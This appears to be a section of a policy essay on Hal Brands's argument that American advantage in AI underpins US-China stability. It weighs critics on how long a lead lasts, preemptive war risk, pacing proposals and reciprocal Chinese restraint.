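Jacquelyn Schneider's chapter bears on how that state would react. Drawing on experiments and war games, some of them her own, she finds that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". This helps Brands, since people often worry that a large American lead would frighten China into striking first. But it is awkward for the peaking-power thesis, in which fear of decline drives states to war. It also suggests a different danger for Brands to address, that a long lead could easily make American officials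 overconfident. The findings are limited, though, because players in a war game aren't risking their own country.

Alnajar finds more empirical evidence in the book than is usual for a policy collection, and praises the chapters on export controls, cyber operations and first-mover advantage, meaning any lasting gain from reaching a technology before rivals do. Not all the contributors agree with Brands. Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity, which would eliminate any first-mover advantage. In his concluding chapter, Brands accepts that first movers are "eventually overtaken", but Alnajar reads him as applying this to the leads of America's rivals and not to America's own.

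Alnajar also points out that the book has no Chinese or Indian contributors and none from the Global South. This matters more for Brands's thesis than it would for a book on chip supply, because stability depends on what the other side, here China, decides to do.

### Advantage and allies

Brands's thesis is about "US advantage", but the United States doesn't produce that advantage alone. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an eighteen-page text from the same press and probably a chapter of the book, argues that a lead in AI won't easily turn into dominance. Even the leading powers rely on resources and partners abroad, have trouble getting people and institutions to adopt AI, and must get their societies through the upheaval it brings. The text therefore recommends building strong national capacity while shaping cooperation with others, and managing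 dependence, since no country can escape it.

Brands would probably agree with much of this. In the AEI interview, he said that the United States can only manage the China challenge by operating at scale, which means pooling supply chains and industry with friendly countries. The need for this had just become clear when China's export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, pushed the Trump administration into deals on critical minerals with Australia, Japan and others.

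Brands also described how easily Washington could damage these partnerships. He was in South Korea the week after American immigration officers raided a site in Georgia. Koreans saw the raid as a national humiliation, and their government was meanwhile defending an unpopular promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. South Korean companies produce much of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, so a quarrel with Seoul could weaken the United States' position in AI even if American laboratories stayed ahead.

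### Two columns in October 2026

Brands returned to these subjects in October 2026 with *AI Is Redrawing the Map of the US-China Rivalry* and *The Pentagon Needs More Than Killer Drones*, which the American Enterprise Institute dates to 13 and 20 October. The first title suggests that AI is changing which places matter in the rivalry. The Gulf data centers that worried Brands in 2025 are a good example, because they drew Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates into a contest that his earlier work had set mainly in the western Pacific.

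In the earlier AEI interview, Brands expected AI to help in a war over Taiwan by giving commanders a better picture of the fighting and coordinating swarms of small weapons. Asked whether the United States could build enough drones, Brands said probably not for a war that began the next day. Brands was more optimistic about a war three or four years away, provided that the Pentagon moved quickly and worked with friendly countries. The main example was Ukraine, a drone power from which American forces could learn a lot. The title of the October 2026 column warns that even a good supply of drones won't be enough.

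## Does American advantage make AI safer, and can AI be slowed?

Brands argues that American advantage is the bedrock of stability in the AGI era. This works as policy only if the United States can keep its lead and China responds cautiously. Critics, including some writing in Brands's own book, dispute both conditions.

### How long a lead can last

Mark Leonard predicts in *Geopolitics of AI* that AI will become a commodity, which is the most direct challenge to the idea of a lasting American lead. Buyers can get a commodity, such as wheat, in much the same quality from many sellers. AI could go the same way, because research spreads, engineers change employers and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Leonard thinks the deeper contest will then be about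 values, and about whose idea of a human being is built into the software everyone uses.

Alnajar, the book's reviewer, argues that the bedrock of Brands's position "dissolves" if the United States can't hold its lead. According to the review, Brands treats Leonard's chapter in his introduction as a scenario about alliances breaking up and doesn't answer the commodity argument. Yet in his concluding chapter, which Johns Hopkins University Press lists as "Seeking Stability in the Age of AGI", Brands accepts that rivals eventually overtake first movers. He could reply that a temporary lead is still worth having, as Britain's industrial lead was. That is a reasonable defense, but it makes advantage a way to gain time, and Washington then needs a plan for using that time.

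China could also stay a few months behind for years without overtaking the United States. How much such a lead matters depends on the use. A few months with a model that finds software flaws no other model can find could be very valuable to an intelligence agency. The same lead matters much less to a manufacturer that needs years to reorganize its factories around AI.

In her chapter, Rebecca Patterson examines which countries will gain most economically from AI. In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, an August 2026 podcast episode with Mallaby, she declines to name a winner. She thinks it is premature to assume that the United States will remain the leader in developing AI, let alone profit most from it. The factors in her framework are talent, capital, energy and public support.

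China does well on talent and the United States on capital. For spending, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* and CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download*, from a Canadian think tank, give figures that can stand beside Patterson's:

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's share of the world's top AI researchers | 32% | 37% | The Economist, cited by Patterson and Mallaby |
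| Private investment in AI, 2024 | About $109 billion | About $9 billion | CIGI |
| Large companies' spending plans | $650 billion in 2026 by four companies | Over $53 billion in three years by Alibaba | Brookings |

If the trend of the past decade continued, researchers based in China would outnumber those in the United States two to one in 2028, though Mallaby notes that the trend may not continue. Patterson also cites China's large lead in AI patents, while conceding that patents don't guarantee impact. The investment figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. The latest five-year plan there commits the government further to AI.

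Energy and public support may limit the United States more than money does. The largest American data centers now need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Their owners therefore depend on power plants, grid connections and neighbors willing to accept both, and more money can secure these only so much faster.

The best evidence for Brands's position is that Chinese AI laboratories are short of computing power. Brookings attributes the shortage to American export controls and limited capital, and finds a clear American lead on benchmarks from mathematics to long autonomous tasks. But the benchmarks don't show how long Chinese developers would need to catch up, and the lead depends partly on controls that a president can loosen.

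A military lead may be harder to keep. Scharre (2026), who also wrote a chapter for Brands's book, argues that the United States won't have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. He calls the conflict with Iran the first taste of an era in which affordable technology helps smaller states and armed groups do more damage than their size would suggest. His argument applies mostly to cheap weapons, and the United States could still lead in the most capable models. But to preserve its military lead, those models would have to offset the advantage it loses to cheap drones.

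### One race or several

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, thinks neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in AI. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race*, he criticizes the Trump administration's 2025 plan because it treats AI like the space race, with one finish line and one winner.

The main reason is that AI has many parts, including chips, models, robots, and the companies and armies that use them, and an edge in one doesn't automatically carry over to the rest. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) reports that American companies lead in software and in large models that act as agents, while China leads in physical AI, which means robots and other machines that AI controls. Trump made a divided outcome more likely in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second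 most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China.

Kahl still cares which country leads in AI. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he told Christopher Chivvis that if China dominated AI worldwide, other countries would be using models with the Communist Party's values built in.

Brands can accept most of this, since he has already told Pethokoukis that several AI races are under way. His strongest reply would be that a competition can have high stakes without a finish line. The Cold War had no finish line, and American and Soviet officials never agreed on a score, but the balance of power between them still affected how hundreds of millions of people lived. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, similarly argues that technology races are about politics. The United States and China want different world orders, and AI is a means to the power to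 shape one.

This answers Kahl's objection to the word "race", but it makes Brands's thesis harder to state. If there are several contests, the United States could be ahead in models and behind in robots, so "US advantage" no longer has one clear meaning, and Brands would have to say which lead keeps the peace. If a war over Taiwan depended on who could replace lost drones faster, a lead on model benchmarks might not deter Beijing.

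### How China might react to a large lead

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* sets out how a large American lead could cause a war. The argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people:

1. The United States and China avoid war partly because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons.
2. Superintelligence might let its owner disable the other side's weapons, for example through cyberattacks.
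3. Chinese planners who saw the United States getting close would have to choose between permanent subordination and attacking first.
4. They might attack in a limited way, by striking or hacking American data centers.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* starts from a similar fear but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that no state will bid for AI supremacy if every state expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. The article calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. One weakness of the analogy is that a nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a government would have to guess how close a rival was to superintelligence. A wrong guess could start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

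American analysts already think about stopping China in this way. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. It also advised Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China developed it first. An exercise is far from a decision to attack, but if Washington would consider intervening against a Chinese lead, Brands needs a reason to think Beijing wouldn't consider doing the same against an American one.

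Jacquelyn Schneider's work offers one. Schneider directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming program and, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, has run games on AI and escalation for several years. Players in a war game act as a government in an invented crisis. Researchers can change what the players know or which weapons they have, then compare their decisions. According to Schneider's chapter, fear leads to first strikes far less often than anger or overconfidence does. This finding counts against step 3 above, which relies on fear.

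But a crisis in a game lasts only a few hours, so it can't do much to recreate the outlook of the Chinese planners in the AI Frontiers argument, who expect to be subordinate forever.

Schneider also warns in an article on military AI that people tend to overestimate new technology. This could raise international tensions and lead commanders to make critical errors by trusting systems that fail. She recommends overseeing the systems during development and training officers to question their answers. American officials might overestimate their AI and attempt something it can't deliver, or Chinese officials might react to an American capability that doesn't exist.

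These objections to Brands partly conflict. If Leonard is right that leads soon disappear, China can wait, just as a rising state does in the first step of the peaking-power thesis. The argument that China might attack in desperation assumes an American lead that lasts and threatens China's nuclear forces. Brands's thesis is therefore most plausible for a moderate lead, large enough to discourage aggression but too small to threaten China's ability to retaliate.

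In that case, Washington would need to convince Beijing that it isn't trying to neutralize China's nuclear weapons, and a policy of advantage alone doesn't include such an assurance. Mazarr, the RAND analyst who favors mutual restraint, includes one in his proposal, and Brands credits Reagan with offering Moscow something similar.

AI might also weaken the fear of decline that Brands and Beckley see in Beijing. One source of that fear is China's shrinking workforce, and Beckley's chapter in the book is about AI and demographics. If robots and software can replace enough workers, China would have less of one of the main reasons for haste in the peaking-power thesis.

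### Pacing and Chinese restraint

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Leaders of rival companies soon backed the idea. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards among democracies and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments.

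Brands responded on 16 September in the column *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*. According to the American Enterprise Institute's summary, he argues that if the United States is considering a pause or pacing, it must also "get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint".

If the United States and China normally improve their models at the same rate, and the United States slows to a fraction *r* of that rate while China carries on, an American lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *r*) months. At half speed, a six-month lead would last a year, and a two-year lead, the most that American officials estimated in 2025, would last four years. In practice a lead would probably last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Even so, the United States couldn't slow down alone for long and expect to stay ahead unless its lead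 were large.

"Ensuring" restraint could mean imposing it through export controls on chips, which slow Chinese developers without Beijing's agreement. Brands was already defending these controls in August 2025. But they can't stop China from training models on the chips it has, and they don't make anyone there work on safety.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This is a serious problem for a plan to slow down and stay ahead. If both sides slow equally, the American lead survives, so a deal that seemed fair to the United States could look to China like a promise never to catch up.

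Salib argues that Washington should be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to give up throttling in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. But China could retaliate, and it has already shown through its controls on rare earths that it can hurt American industry. Brands could instead propose a common limit on AI capability, which China would be allowed to reach at its own pace. The United States would give up part of its advantage in exchange for a deal Beijing might sign.

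Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, are more hopeful about cooperation. They don't think either country is ready to slow down, but they see many issues the two governments could discuss. Their approach would require less of Beijing than Brands's condition does, since the two sides can discuss particular dangers without settling who is ahead. It also fits Brands's reading of the Cold War, in which negotiating with a rival is part of competing with it.

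Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting because of concern about catastrophic risks. Three months earlier, Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) had seen little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

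Brands doesn't expect much from summits. In its November summary of one of his columns, the American Enterprise Institute called a meeting in Shenzhen "ridiculous" and great-power competition "unrelenting".

Opponents of any slowdown think that even a short delay is too dangerous. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, relies on an argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons. Brose argues that the United States could have caught up with a Soviet lead in missiles during the Cold War by building more of them. But because AI helps to build better AI, a country that falls behind may fall further behind with each generation and never recover. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also opposes Amodei's plan.

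Brose's company would profit from faster military spending, but his argument still deserves an answer. If a lead in AI compounded as quickly as he suggests, Chinese companies should have been falling further behind, but in August 2025 Brands saw them closing in on the American leaders. The effect could grow stronger as AI does more of the research, but then China has the same reason to fear an American lead, and racing ahead makes the preventive attack in the AI Frontiers argument more likely. Brands's position is better than Thiessen's because it allows for a slowdown if China can be brought to slow down too.

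On 16 November Brands published another column, *How the US Can Survive the AI Danger Zone*. The title reuses "danger zone" from his and Beckley's book on China, which suggests that he sees the danger from AI as temporary too. That view fits pacing quite well, since slowing down makes most sense if the extra time leads to better safeguards.

### Loss of control

Brands discussed the risk of people losing control of an AI system most fully in the November 2025 interview with Pethokoukis, where he called for taking it seriously while still competing. He didn't estimate its probability, propose safeguards or say what evidence would justify stopping development.

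In 2025 Brands argued that other countries would move ahead even if the United States didn't. Ten months later, in the September 2026 column, he partly changed his position and wrote that the United States could slow down, as long as it made sure that China did too.

The thesis of *Geopolitics of AI* also depends on control, because a powerful AI system gives the United States an advantage only while Americans can direct it. A laboratory that hurries to stay ahead has less time to check that it can control its systems. If China held back, some of the pressure to hurry would ease, but American companies would still be competing with one another.
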